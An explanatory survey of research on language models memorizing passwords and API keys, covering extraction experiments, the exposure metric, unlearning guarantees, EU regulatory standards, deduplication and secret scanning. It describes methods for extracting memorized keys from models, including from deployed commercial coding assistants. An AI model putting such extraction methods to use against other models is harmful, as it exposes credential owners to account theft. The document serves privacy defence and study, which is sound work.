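# Can memorized credentials be removed from a language model's weights with verifiable guarantees?

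## What does it mean for a model to have memorized a credential?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code, and some of that code contains passwords and access keys that their owners never meant to publish. A trained model will sometimes reproduce one of these strings exactly, which researchers have measured since at least 2018. It is harder to determine whether anyone can remove a particular secret from a finished model and prove to an outsider that it is gone.

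A *credential* is a secret string that grants access to something, such as a password or an API key. A program sends an API key to an online service to show which account the program belongs to. Here, *key* means either a password or an API key.

### How a key gets into the weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers that determine its output, some 600,000 of them in the smallest networks this research has used and billions in current ones. The model handles text as *tokens*, pieces of a few characters each. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. For a text of N tokens, the training loss is

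loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁ … x_{N−1})]

and it is low when each token that actually came next had a high probability. The training program takes a small batch of text, works out how each weight would have to change for the loss to fall, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next batch.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* that the training objective treats the tokens of a secret key like any other tokens. If anything, a key gets more of the training signal than the code around it, because its tokens are so hard to predict. Once the model has learned the general format of keys, training can lower the loss on a particular key further only by making that exact string more likely in that context.

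Keys reach the training data mostly through carelessness. A programmer pastes one into a source file to get something working, then uploads the file to a public site such as GitHub. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Meli, McNiece and Reaves, who found exposed credentials in more than 100,000 GitHub repositories and thousands of new ones every day. Keys may also come from private data. In a 2026 complaint Zhao and colleagues also cite, a user alleged that the coding tool ZCode had uploaded complete project histories without clear consent. Such a history can still contain a key the programmer has deleted.

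### Why a key is unlike other text

Most commercial keys follow a published format. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched public code in five programming languages for six such formats and ended up with 25,353 files (*Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*). A test key for the payment company Stripe, for example, has a fixed prefix followed by 24 letters and digits. Each of those characters has 62 possible values, or about 5.95 bits, so 24 random ones have roughly 143 bits of *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable a string is. At 128 bits, a convenient round figure, a single guess at a random key succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, about 3 in 10³⁹.

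Only copies of a randomly generated key carry information about it, so if a model reproduces the key, the key must have appeared in its training data or prompt. By contrast, thousands of sentences support the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and a model could lose any one of them without losing the fact.

A model that reproduces ordinary text may have guessed it rather than memorized it. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the beginnings of passages from the Pile, a public dataset, and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset, completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases. A model of similar size trained on the Pile completed 40%. A random 128-bit key has no pattern to guess from, so a model that completes one has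 almost certainly memorized it.

Finally, a key works only if every character is correct, whereas a paraphrase can still convey a fact. A nearly correct key can still do harm, because someone who has a 24-character Stripe key with one wrong character, and doesn't know which one is wrong, has 24 × 61 = 1,464 possibilities left to try.

All this holds for randomly generated keys. But a password that a person chose may be a common word followed by a year, and a model can produce that without having seen it next to the account it protects.

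### Extraction from a known prefix

A model has memorized a random key if it assigns the key a far higher probability than it would if it had never seen it. We can bound the probability for an unseen key without an experiment. The probabilities of all possible keys add up to at most one, so a model that has never seen a random 128-bit key assigns it, on average, a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

*Extraction* means getting the model to output the string. Carlini, Lee and colleagues define it for a known prefix. A string s is extractable with k tokens of context if s directly follows some k-token passage in the training data and the model, given that passage, produces s by *greedy decoding*, which takes the most likely token at every step. Extraction in this sense is often called *verbatim memorization*.

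Whether the test counts a string as memorized depends on how much context the tester supplies. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their test sequences from a model with six billion weights when they supplied 50 tokens of context, and 65% when they supplied 450. The test set over-represented repeated passages, so these percentages don't measure how much of the training data the model memorized. But the increase means that a failed extraction doesn't prove a string is absent, because the prompt may have been too short.

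### Exposure

An earlier paper, *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), introduced a graded measure of memorization. The researchers planted *canaries*, random strings of a known format, in training data so that they knew exactly what had gone in and how often. In one case they added a sentence containing the number 281265017 to a small collection of financial news, trained a network on the result, and then used the network to score the same sentence with every possible nine-digit number. The planted number ranked first out of a billion and was about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

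*Exposure* turns that rank into bits:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true key)

A nine-digit number has 10⁹ possible values, so the candidate ranked first has the maximum exposure, log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 29.9. A number the network has never seen typically ranks near the middle of the list, which gives an exposure of about 1. For a random 128-bit key, the maximum exposure is 128.

| Rank of the true key | Exposure (bits) | What an attacker faces |
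|---|---|---|
| 2¹²⁷ | 1 | No help from the model |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 28 | About 10³⁰ guesses, still hopeless |
| 2⁴⁰ | 88 | About a trillion guesses |
| 2²⁰ | 108 | About a million guesses |
| 1 | 128 | The first guess is right |

What an exposure of 28 means therefore depends on the secret. For a nine-digit number, it puts the true value among the first four guesses. For a 128-bit key, it is clear evidence that the model has retained something, but too little to help a thief find the key.

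Nobody can score all 2¹²⁸ candidates for a 128-bit key, so one workaround is to compare the true key with a random sample. But ranking above a million random decoys only establishes an exposure of about 20 bits. To estimate higher exposures, Carlini, Liu and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the sample's scores and extrapolated. The fit was very good for their nine-digit numbers, where they could check it against the full list, but no such check is possible for a 128-bit key.

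If the model gives the true key probability p after its usual context, the key's rank is at most 1/p, because no more than 1/p candidates can be as likely or more likely. If p is 2⁻¹⁰, the rank is at most 1,024 and the exposure is at least 118, and sampling from the model in that context will produce the key about once in 1,024 tries. A low p is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorized the key, since another context might raise it.

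High exposure and easy extraction are related but distinct. In the nine-digit experiment the likeliest first digit after the prefix was 0, although the planted number began with 2, so greedy decoding from that prefix would have gone wrong at once. A more thorough search found the number anyway. Across many networks with about 2³⁰ candidates, Carlini and colleagues could always extract the canary when its estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The extrapolated estimate can exceed the true maximum of 30.)

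They also found that memorization began in the first pass over the data and peaked when the network's performance on unseen text was best, so it was not a symptom of training for too long. Standard remedies for overfitting left the canaries extractable. When they trained networks on the emails of Enron employees, they also extracted three of the ten real credit card and social security numbers they tested.

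*Secrets Everywhere* (2026), a study of models that predict people's movements, says the metric has influenced audits of production systems, and OpenAI researchers were still using it in October 2026.

### How common the problem is

The largest count of sensitive strings in training code comes from *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also proposes a method for editing such strings out of a model. A pattern-matching tool flagged 939,665 of 5.3 million Python files from a public training set, about 18%. "Sensitive" strings here include email addresses and IP addresses as well as keys, so a programmer's email in a copyright notice is enough for a file to be flagged.

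They then tested two small code models on the flagged passages. At each position, they supplied the true preceding text and checked whether the model's top choice for the next token was right. About 7% of all training files scored above the threshold for memorization.

That threshold is low. It is the models' average score on code they had never seen, with 46% of tokens correct for one model and 49% for the other. A model that gets half the tokens of a 128-bit key right may still leave 64 bits unknown. The comparison code was also in languages the models had not trained on, such as Ruby and Rust, which probably lowered the threshold further. The 7% is best read as the share of files with some sign of memorization in a sensitive passage, not as an estimate of how many keys a person could extract. Chu and colleagues did find strong cases. For each of five models, they collected 10,000 samples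 in which the model got roughly 90% or more of the tokens right.

Studies of keys alone give smaller and firmer numbers. In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) tested six code-completion tools with 900 prompts covering 18 kinds of key. GitHub Copilot returned 2,702 strings in a correct key format, 200 of which were found on GitHub. Most of the rest were presumably made up, since a model that has learned a key format can generate new strings in it indefinitely. The 200 matches are very unlikely to be chance. Even if GitHub held a billion Stripe test keys, a random string in that format would match one of them with a probability of about 2⁻¹¹³. But the only two keys the researchers confirmed as valid were examples from Stripe's own documentation.

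Nie and colleagues tested five open code models whose token probabilities they could read. They used 1,200 prompts, each containing the code that came before a real key in a public file. They counted an output as real if the service accepted it, or if a GitHub search found it and it was not just a usage example. The totals for each model ranged from 95 real keys to 358 for CodeLlama-13B, and added up to 1,076.

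They also described how token probabilities change over the course of a memorized key. The first few tokens have low probability because many keys could follow the same prefix, and then the probabilities rise. By the tenth token, the probabilities in their sample of 100 real Google keys were all above 0.9, while those of many invented keys were scattered between 0 and 0.9.

The most recent evidence concerns *black-box* access, where the tester sees only the model's output. In a controlled test, Zhao and colleagues put 100 keys from each of five providers into code snippets and used the snippets to fine-tune three open models, each with seven or eight billion weights. (*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a small, specialized dataset.) Greedy decoding then recovered an average of 28.0 of each provider's 100 keys from DeepSeek-Coder, 30.0 from Qwen2.5-Coder and 44.2 from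 Llama 3. The results for individual providers ranged from 3 Stripe test keys in one model to 59 Google keys in another. The researchers' own method raised the averages to between 35 and 49.

These rates do not carry over to pretrained models. Each provider's training set consisted of 100 snippets, all containing a key, whereas in a pretraining corpus a key is a few characters among trillions. The test shows that models of this size can store many random keys and that the keys can be recovered from the models' output alone, but it does not measure how many keys they memorize in ordinary training.

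Zhao and colleagues obtained three keys from Qwen3-27B, one from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5, and found all six on GitHub. For ethical reasons, they did not test the keys against the live services. Some may have been documentation examples, like the two Stripe keys above, and owners may have already revoked others. The six examples don't show how often models output such keys, but they do show that deployed commercial systems can output key strings that exist in public code.

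### Why repetition matters most

The number of times a key appears in the training data is the strongest known predictor, among those available before training, of whether a model will memorize it. Carlini, Lee and colleagues grouped training passages by number of copies, from two to about 900, with 1,000 passages in each group. The share they could extract from the model rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies. Models did reproduce some passages with only a few copies, though rarely, which limits what *deduplication*, the deletion of repeated text before training, can achieve. A model ten times larger also reproduced 19 percentage points more of the test set. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) confirms both trends and adds that, among passages with few copies, models are less likely to memorize the more complex ones. If random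 keys behave like other complex text, a key that appears once is hard to memorize.

The Secret Sharer's training curves show how repetition strengthens memorization. Exposure jumped each time a batch contained the canary. Between those batches it drifted, sometimes downward, as other text changed the weights. A second copy pushes the weights in the same direction again before the effect of the first has faded. Only copies of a key can reinforce it this way, whereas paraphrases and related statements can help reinforce a fact.

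Memorization depends on the number of copies of a particular string, and the popularity of a key format can be a misleading guide to it. Nie and colleagues found Google keys in 15,123 files and Stripe test keys in only 569, yet the models output Stripe keys most often. They attributed this to the Stripe keys' short, simple format. Another explanation, which they did not test, is that programmers copy the same example keys from tutorials and documentation, so a few Stripe strings recur many times while each Google key belongs to one project.

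Memorization also depends on the amount of training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues planted canaries in a training run of Smart Compose, Google's email-completion model, on a billion word sequences. Even 10,000 copies of a canary produced an exposure of only 10, far too little for extraction. In a small network trained with many passes over five megabytes of news, one copy was enough to make extraction possible.

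*Unmasking the Secret Code*, an October 2026 study from OpenAI (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), shows that exposure can depend on when a canary appears in training as well as how often. The researchers fine-tuned models on canaries with four-digit codes, for which the maximum exposure is 13.3. In one small model, median exposure was 4 after eight appearances and reached the maximum after sixteen. But eight appearances gave an exposure of 3.3 when they came early in training and 6.8 when they came late.

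The text around the secret code had the largest effect. When the input already contained the code and the model only had to repeat it, the model learned to copy and stored almost nothing. After 64 appearances, the median exposure in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, was below 1.2. When the code was hidden from the input, 16 appearances were enough for exposure to reach its maximum. A key that occurs once in a source file is closer to the hidden case, because the model cannot copy it from earlier in the file.

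Schwarzschild and colleagues found that canaries that appeared twice were undetectable when every canary in the run appeared twice, but clearly detectable when other canaries in the run appeared up to 64 times. An auditor who plants a canary twice and finds no trace of it therefore cannot conclude that a real key that appeared twice also left no trace. These were fine-tuning experiments, and pretraining may behave differently.

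## What would a guarantee of removal have to promise?

When a developer tells a key's owner that a model no longer contains the key, the developer could mean several things. The developer may have trained a new model on data without the key, or may only have prompted the old model a few thousand times without it producing the key. The table lists five possible promises, strongest first, and what each would mean for a random 128-bit key.

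| Promise | What it implies for the key | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The key never entered training | The weights are no help, and each guess succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ | A complete record of everything that went into the weights |
| The model is identical to one retrained without the key | The same | The developer found every copy of the key and specified the retraining exactly |
| The model is provably close to the retrained one | Guessing works little better than chance, if the error terms in the proof are small | The real training run meets the conditions of the proof |
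| Any attacker needs at least 2^b queries | At b = 40, about a trillion queries | The attacker sees only the model's outputs |
| The model passed a set of tests | The tested prompts did not produce the key | Attackers will do no better than the testers |

### If the key never entered training

The strongest promise is that the weights contain no information about the key, and it also has the shortest proof. Let K be the key, drawn at random from 2¹²⁸ equally likely strings. Let D be the training data and R the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the files. The training program computes the weights W from D and R alone. Suppose D and R are independent of K, meaning that a different key would not have changed the probability of any particular D and R. Then W is also independent of K, because a calculation cannot add information about the key that its inputs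 lack.

An attacker who has W can read every number in it, prompt the model, train it further, or run any program on it for as long as they like. All of this ends in a guess G, which depends only on W and on the attacker's own random choices. So G is independent of K too, and the chance that it is right is

P(G = K) = Σₖ P(G = k) · P(K = k) = 2⁻¹²⁸ · Σₖ P(G = k) = 2⁻¹²⁸

because the probabilities of all possible guesses add up to one. With q guesses the chance is at most q · 2⁻¹²⁸, which for a trillion guesses is about 3 in 10²⁷. An attacker who finds the key in an old GitHub repository will still succeed, but without any help from the model.

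The proof assumes only that D and R were independent of the key. It holds for any model design and any amount of attacker computing power, so no future extraction technique can weaken it. A developer can support the independence assumption only with a record of what went into the weights. The assumption is false in three common situations.

The most obvious remaining source of the key is another copy of it. A developer may delete the file that the owner complained about but miss the same key in a copied project, a log file or an encoded form that a search for the exact string will not find. Text written by another model that had memorized the key would also count as a source.

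An earlier *checkpoint*, a saved set of weights from which training continues, can also carry the key. Developers often build a new model by training an older one further. If the older model was trained on the key, the new model's starting weights depend on K even if the new data doesn't contain it. The record therefore has to go back to the original random weights. It also has to cover the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because developers usually build its vocabulary from a sample of text.

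Finally, a cleaning tool may replace the key with a placeholder that reveals something about it. A fixed word such as "REMOVED" reveals nothing about the key's value. One asterisk per character reveals the length. This is harmless for a Stripe test key, whose length is public, but it helps someone guessing a password. A placeholder that can take m values multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most m. If a tool left the last four characters of a 24-character Stripe key visible, it would reveal about 24 of the key's 143 bits. A placeholder made from a *hash*, a fixed-length value computed from the key, is riskier for passwords, because an attacker who recovers the hash can test likely passwords against it.

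### Matching a retrained model

A developer who discovers the key after training can no longer promise that the model was trained without it. *Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influences it. The data to remove is the *forget set*, and the rest is the *retain set*. The standard of comparison is a *retrained reference model*, the model the developer would get by training from scratch on the retain set alone.

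The definition of *exact unlearning* in *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) requires the unlearned model to have the same probability distribution over weights as the retrained one. The definition compares distributions because two training runs with different random choices produce different weights even on the same data. If the retain set is independent of the key, so is the retrained model. An exactly unlearned model then has the same distribution whatever the key was, so it is also independent of the key, and each guess an attacker makes again has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of being right.

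*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) points out that "the model trained without the forget set" does not identify a single set of weights. The result also depends on how the remaining examples are batched, the learning rate at each step, and the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The paper therefore defines the target as one particular run, which follows the recorded plan of the original run but replaces each deleted example with a fixed dummy text that has no effect on the loss. For a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights and a random 5% of the examples deleted, the replayed model matched the target bit for bit.

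This works only if the developer recorded the plan during the original training, kept a checkpoint from before the first deleted example, and can recreate the software and hardware environment. Even a perfect match is evidence only about the procedure because, as Abdullah X acknowledges, one cannot tell from the weights alone whether training used a given example.

*Certified unlearning* relaxes identity to provable closeness. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual definition, which has two error terms, ε and δ. For every set S of possible weights,

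P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning. S can be the set of all weights from which a certain attack would recover the key, so the chance of recovering a random 128-bit key is at most e^ε · 2⁻¹²⁸ + δ.

Some papers measure how close the models' outputs are on certain prompts instead of how close their weights are. A guarantee based on outputs does not protect against an attacker with *white-box* access, who can read the weights. The proofs also hold only under certain conditions. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers developed nearly all these methods for models that sort inputs into categories, and that a method can lose its guarantee in practice while still seeming to work.

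### A minimum number of queries

The owner of a key may care less about a hypothetical retrained model than about how much work it would take to extract the key from the real one. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) defines a model service as *(l, b)-inextractable* for a set of protected texts if any attacker who sees only its outputs needs at least 2^b queries, on average, to obtain any protected string of l or more tokens. This follows the convention in cryptography, where b-bit security means that breaking a system takes about 2^b units of work.

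Let p be the highest probability with which a single query can return the string. After n independent tries the attacker has succeeded with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average number of tries needed is 1/p. So

b = −log₂ p

for the most easily extracted string in the set. If the model produces a key on the first try with certainty, b is 0. For a random 128-bit key, any b above 128 is meaningless, because the attacker would do better to ignore the model and guess.

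To estimate b, Liu and colleagues feed the model the true text and record the rank it gives the correct token at each position. Many services let users restrict sampling to the model's top few choices. Even an attacker who knew the best setting for every position could not obtain a token of rank r with probability above 1/r, so p is at most the product of 1/r over all positions. If a key is 20 tokens long and the correct token is always the model's second choice, p is at most 2⁻²⁰, and the attacker needs at least about a million queries. At b = 40, an attacker sending a thousand queries a second would need about 35 years.

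The estimate covers every sampling setting but not every prompt. Liu and colleagues prompt the model with all the text that originally came before the string, because that worked best in their experiments with a small model trained on emails. Prompts that took hundreds of times more queries to construct did barely better than the last 50 tokens of the original text. But if a developer has edited the model to stop it from producing a key after its usual context, that context may no longer be the best prompt, and the estimated b could be far too high.

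The guarantee also weakens as the number of protected strings grows. An attacker who needs only one of M keys gains up to log₂ M bits, which is about 20 bits for a million keys.

More fundamentally, b describes a service rather than a set of weights. In one test, Liu and colleagues measured the share of book passages an attacker could extract within 2³² queries. Two kinds of further training reduced the share from 20% to 0.4%, and limits on what users could see and control reduced it to 0.03%. Those limits don't change the weights, so they give no protection if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them.

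### Closeness and query cost are different things

One might expect a model that is nearly indistinguishable from one trained without a text to be safe against extraction of that text. Liu and colleagues prove that neither property guarantees the other. Their proof compares two upper limits. Let p₀ be the chance of producing the text without having trained on it. If δ is zero, a guarantee with parameter ε limits an attacker's advantage in telling the two models apart to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). It limits the chance of extracting the text to

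e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀)

The limit on extraction is higher than the limit on telling the models apart whenever p₀ is above (e^ε − 1)/(3e^ε − 1), which never exceeds 1/3. For a famous line of poetry that almost any model completes correctly, p₀ might be 0.9. At ε = 0.1, the limit on telling the models apart is then 5%, and the limit on extraction is 91%.

Comparing upper limits doesn't show that the actual risks differ, but simple cases do. A model retrained without one copy of the famous line will still recite it. Conversely, a model might end every answer with a certain word if and only if a particular file was in its training data. Anyone could then tell whether the file was there, but the word wouldn't help them recover a key inside it.

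For a random key, p₀ is known in advance and is only 2⁻¹²⁸. The extraction limit could then exceed the limit on distinguishing only if ε were below about 2⁻¹²⁷, far smaller than in any practical guarantee. At ε = 1, the term e^ε · 2⁻¹²⁸ is still below 2⁻¹²⁶, so δ accounts for almost all of the remaining risk. If δ is also tiny, provable closeness to the retrained model implies that extracting the key would take a very large number of queries.

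A model can retain a detectable trace of a key even when that trace is far too weak to help anyone guess the key. The key's owner would probably accept this.

The guarantee is less reassuring for passwords. If an attacker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing a password without the model (p₀ = 0.001), a guarantee with ε = 5 allows that chance to rise to as much as 13% with the model. Nobody knows the true p₀ for a password that a person made up.

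### Passing a set of tests

*Approximate unlearning* relies on tests, rather than a proof, to show that the changed model behaves as if the data were gone. (Some papers also use the word "approximate" for certified unlearning.) For example, the method in *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (Boutet and Magnana, 2025) resets half of the neurons in a model's last layer and then trains the model again while avoiding a list of sensitive terms. In tests on two small models, BERT and GPT-2, the method sharply reduced how often the models produced the listed terms, which was the paper's measure of removal.

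Such a count is weak evidence about a 128-bit key. If a tester samples from one prompt a million times and never sees the key, the usual 95% confidence limit on its probability is about 3 in a million. That corresponds to a b of only 18, and only for that prompt. A tester who can read the model's token probabilities can do much better by calculating the key's probability directly, even when it is too small to observe by sampling. But that result also applies only to the contexts tested. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments in which rephrased prompts, a little more training, or storing the weights at lower precision brought back content that had seemed gone.

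### What should "unlearning" mean?

Researchers use "unlearning" for all of these promises except the promise that the key never entered training, but they disagree about whether the term should be used so broadly. Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, distinguish *removal* of data's influence from *suppression* of outputs. A filter can block an output while the weights still hold the information. Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. A model retrained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman might still draw something very like him, and one retrained without a certain phone number might still generate it.

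Completely removing a random 128-bit key from a model's weights also suppresses its output, except when the key is in the prompt, because the model has no real chance of inventing the same key. A removed phone number could still reappear, since ten digits allow at most ten billion numbers and a model that keeps inventing them has a real chance of producing a particular one.

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a specified dataset, judged against a model retrained without it. They would call everything else suppression, editing or refusal. Their main reason is that a request to forget a fact is defined by a policy about what the model should say, not by a set of training data. For example, if a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone has to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.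 They also object to treating a lower score on the forgotten material as proof of success, since a retrained model might still answer some of the questions using what it learned from other sources.

One objection they address is that it is enough for the model not to answer. They agree that it often is, but not when the influence of the training data itself has to be removed, or when someone may modify the model later. Another objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model just to have a reference. They reply that developers should then name the substitute they used or claim something weaker than unlearning. A random key partly avoids this problem, because we know without retraining that the reference model would give the key an average probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸. Comparing the models in other respects would still require retraining.

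Triantafillou and colleagues propose nearly the opposite vocabulary. They call the deletion of specific examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behavior, including examples outside the forget set. They note that the two goals coincide when the forget set contains every training example of the concept. For a random key, the forget set would have to contain every copy of the key in the training data.

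The choice of definition matters if the developer misses a copy. Suppose the key is in three files and the forget set contains only one. Under Yoon and colleagues' definition, a model that still outputs the key may count as perfectly unlearned, because a model retrained on the other two files would output it too. That is useless to the key's owner, so a guarantee for a credential has to define the forget set as every occurrence of the key, in any form, and not just the file named in the complaint.

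### A legal benchmark

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set a standard for when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous and so falls outside EU data protection law. A person's password may well be personal data, while a company's API key often isn't, so the standard is a benchmark for credentials but doesn't cover all of them.

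The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) requires the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model to be "insignificant" for every person whose data went into training. The likelihood of obtaining that data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. Regulators must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, taking into account cost, time and available technology. They decide case by case, and may expect more testing of a public model than of one only employees can use.

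Under the standard, a developer can offer evidence of resistance to known attacks, or of privacy protections during training, instead of a mathematical proof. A bound on queries would not be enough on its own, because the assessment must also consider direct access to the model. Boutet and Magnana cite the standard as a reason for their work, but their count of repeated terms addresses only part of what it requires.

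Regulators applying the EDPB's 2024 opinion must consider guidance on anonymity from 2014, which the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) would replace. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. According to *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, the same dataset could be personal data for one party and anonymous for another under the draft, depending on what each could realistically do with it. If regulators apply that approach to models, a model could count as anonymous for a customer who can only send it prompts, but not for the developer who holds the weights.

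## Does cleaning the training data keep keys out of the weights?

A developer who wants a model without keys can start by cleaning its training text. People often confuse two ways of doing this. Deduplication removes repeated text but keeps one copy. *Secret scanning* finds strings that may be keys so that a program can *redact* them, or replace them with placeholders. If a key is in 40 files, perfect deduplication leaves it in one file and perfect redaction leaves it in none.

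### How deduplication works

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) described two methods that developers still use. One finds passages of at least 50 tokens that occur in more than one document. It joins all the documents into a single sequence and sorts every position alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the order is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. Identical passages end up next to each other, so the method only has to compare each entry with its neighbor. When two neighbors share at least their first 50 tokens, it deletes the shared passage from one of the documents.

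The other method compares whole documents. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five tokens and measures the similarity of two documents as

s = (runs found in both) / (runs found in either)

Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the program hashes the runs and keeps a short signature for each document. With Lee and colleagues' settings, two documents with similarity s become a candidate pair with probability 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰. That is 99.5% at a similarity of 0.8, 30% at 0.7 and 0.04% at 0.5. A slower comparison then confirms or rejects each candidate pair.

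Some projects combine the two approaches. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) describes using a similar hashing method for short documents, but matching shared passages for documents of more than 6,000 characters because hashing produced false matches among long documents.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of deduplication by training three models with 1.5 billion weights each, one on the web dataset C4 and the others on two deduplicated versions of it. They generated 100,000 unprompted texts from each model. For the model trained on the original data, 1.926% of the output tokens belonged to a passage of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. Removing near-duplicate documents lowered this to 0.189%, and removing repeated passages lowered it to 0.138%.

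Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, explained why the drop was so steep. In the models they studied, a passage with ten copies in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one copy. They also drew a million samples from each of two models by Lee and colleagues. The model trained on the original data reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages from its training data, and the one trained on data without repeated passages reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

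Those figures are for passages of 400 characters. Kandpal and colleagues chose that length because the deduplication had left repeats shorter than 50 tokens in place. Most keys are shorter than 50 tokens. Lee and colleagues warned that deduplication is "not sufficient to remove privacy-sensitive data like bank passwords".

### A key pasted into many files

Suppose a programmer pastes the same 30-token key into two otherwise unrelated files of 500 tokens each. Each file has 496 runs of five tokens, and the two files share only the 26 runs inside the key. Their similarity is 26 / (496 + 496 − 26), or about 0.027, and the chance that the hashing step pairs them is about 2 in 10²⁹. Matching shared passages also misses the key unless at least 20 tokens of neighboring code are the same, because the minimum match is 50 tokens. A key pasted into a thousand such files could therefore remain in all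 of them.

A developer could lower the minimum to 20 tokens, but the program would then also cut license notices and stock phrases out of the middle of documents. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) discusses this trade-off and shows how much repetition ordinary cleaning left in SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens. The dataset's makers had removed near-identical documents, which cut the original data by about half, but more than 700,000 passages still occurred at least 1,000 times each. In a sample of 100 such passages, each also had about 3,000 near-copies that differed in roughly a tenth of their tokens.

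Near-copies add to memorization. Shilov and colleagues trained four models further on text with planted 100-token passages and altered copies of them. A copy with ten tokens replaced strengthened memorization of the original by 0.60 to 0.65 times as much as an exact copy, and a copy with half its tokens replaced still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. A tool that hides only the last few characters of a key therefore leaves behind text that can reinforce the rest. (The planted passages resembled ordinary prose, so the ratios for keys may differ.)

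When programmers paste a key into different projects, the surrounding text changes but the key stays the same. In the closest experiment, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained models with one or eight billion weights on web text with planted passages, each inserted between 0 and 256 times. Some passages were invented biographies with details such as a birthplace, an email address and a random identification string. In one variant, every copy of a biography had different wording but the same details, and researchers could still extract those details from the trained models.

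When the prompt gave only the person's name, the larger model did better after training on many reworded copies than after training on identical ones. When the prompt gave everything except one detail, it picked the right answer from a list 89% of the time after training on reworded copies and 100% after training on identical ones. These scores combine all the details rather than isolating the random strings, but they suggest that a key in many different files may be easier to retrieve with an unfamiliar prompt than a key in many copies of one file.

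### Is one remaining copy safe?

Kandpal and colleagues found that models very rarely reproduced passages that occurred once in the training data. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) fine-tuned a model on 100 books with planted passages, then used its token probabilities to tell those passages from similar ones absent from its training data. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but a planted passage scored higher than an absent one 59% of the time when it was planted once and 90% of the time when it was planted ten times.

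The amount of other training text also affects memorization. Wei and colleagues mixed the same planted passages into either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and models trained on the larger dataset memorized less on nearly every test. Timing had a large effect too. A model that saw the passages only in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end, while one that saw them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model that saw them throughout. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend placing sensitive data early in training. This could help with a whole category of risky files, but a developer who can already identify the files that contain keys might as well redact the keys.

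The random identification strings in the biographies are the part of Hubble most like keys. The models could complete these strings when the prompt contained the whole preceding biography, but not when it contained only the name and the start of the final sentence. Wei and colleagues found that the models produced a generic statement instead of a string after the short prompt, so they treat such results as a lower limit on what the models had memorized.

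None of this proves that a particular single copy is harmless. One copy of a test question with its answer raised the Hubble models' accuracy on some benchmarks. Kandpal and colleagues tested three methods for recognizing training text in a model's output. The best one identified 10% of the passages that appeared once in the dataset, while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of new text. A developer may also train on the dataset several times, which repeats even a passage that appears in it once. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the rate at which a model reproduced training passages, regardless of how many copies the dataset contained.

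These figures are averages over many strings, but the owner of a key needs to know about one. That key may be easier to extract than average if it appears near the end of training, in a file whose opening lines are easy to guess. Limiting the effect of each copy requires a different training method, such as differential privacy, and Kandpal and colleagues point out that even then the effects of several copies can add up.

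### How secret scanners work

Redaction is meant to remove every copy of a key, so it depends on finding them. A scanner's most reliable rules match the key formats that providers use. Zhao and colleagues note that Google's keys start with a fixed prefix, that DeepSeek's usually have 35 characters, and that Claude's have about 108. A rule that combines prefix, permitted characters and length rarely matches anything but a key. A random string of letters and digits has a 62⁻⁶ chance, or about 1 in 57 billion, of starting with a given six-character prefix.

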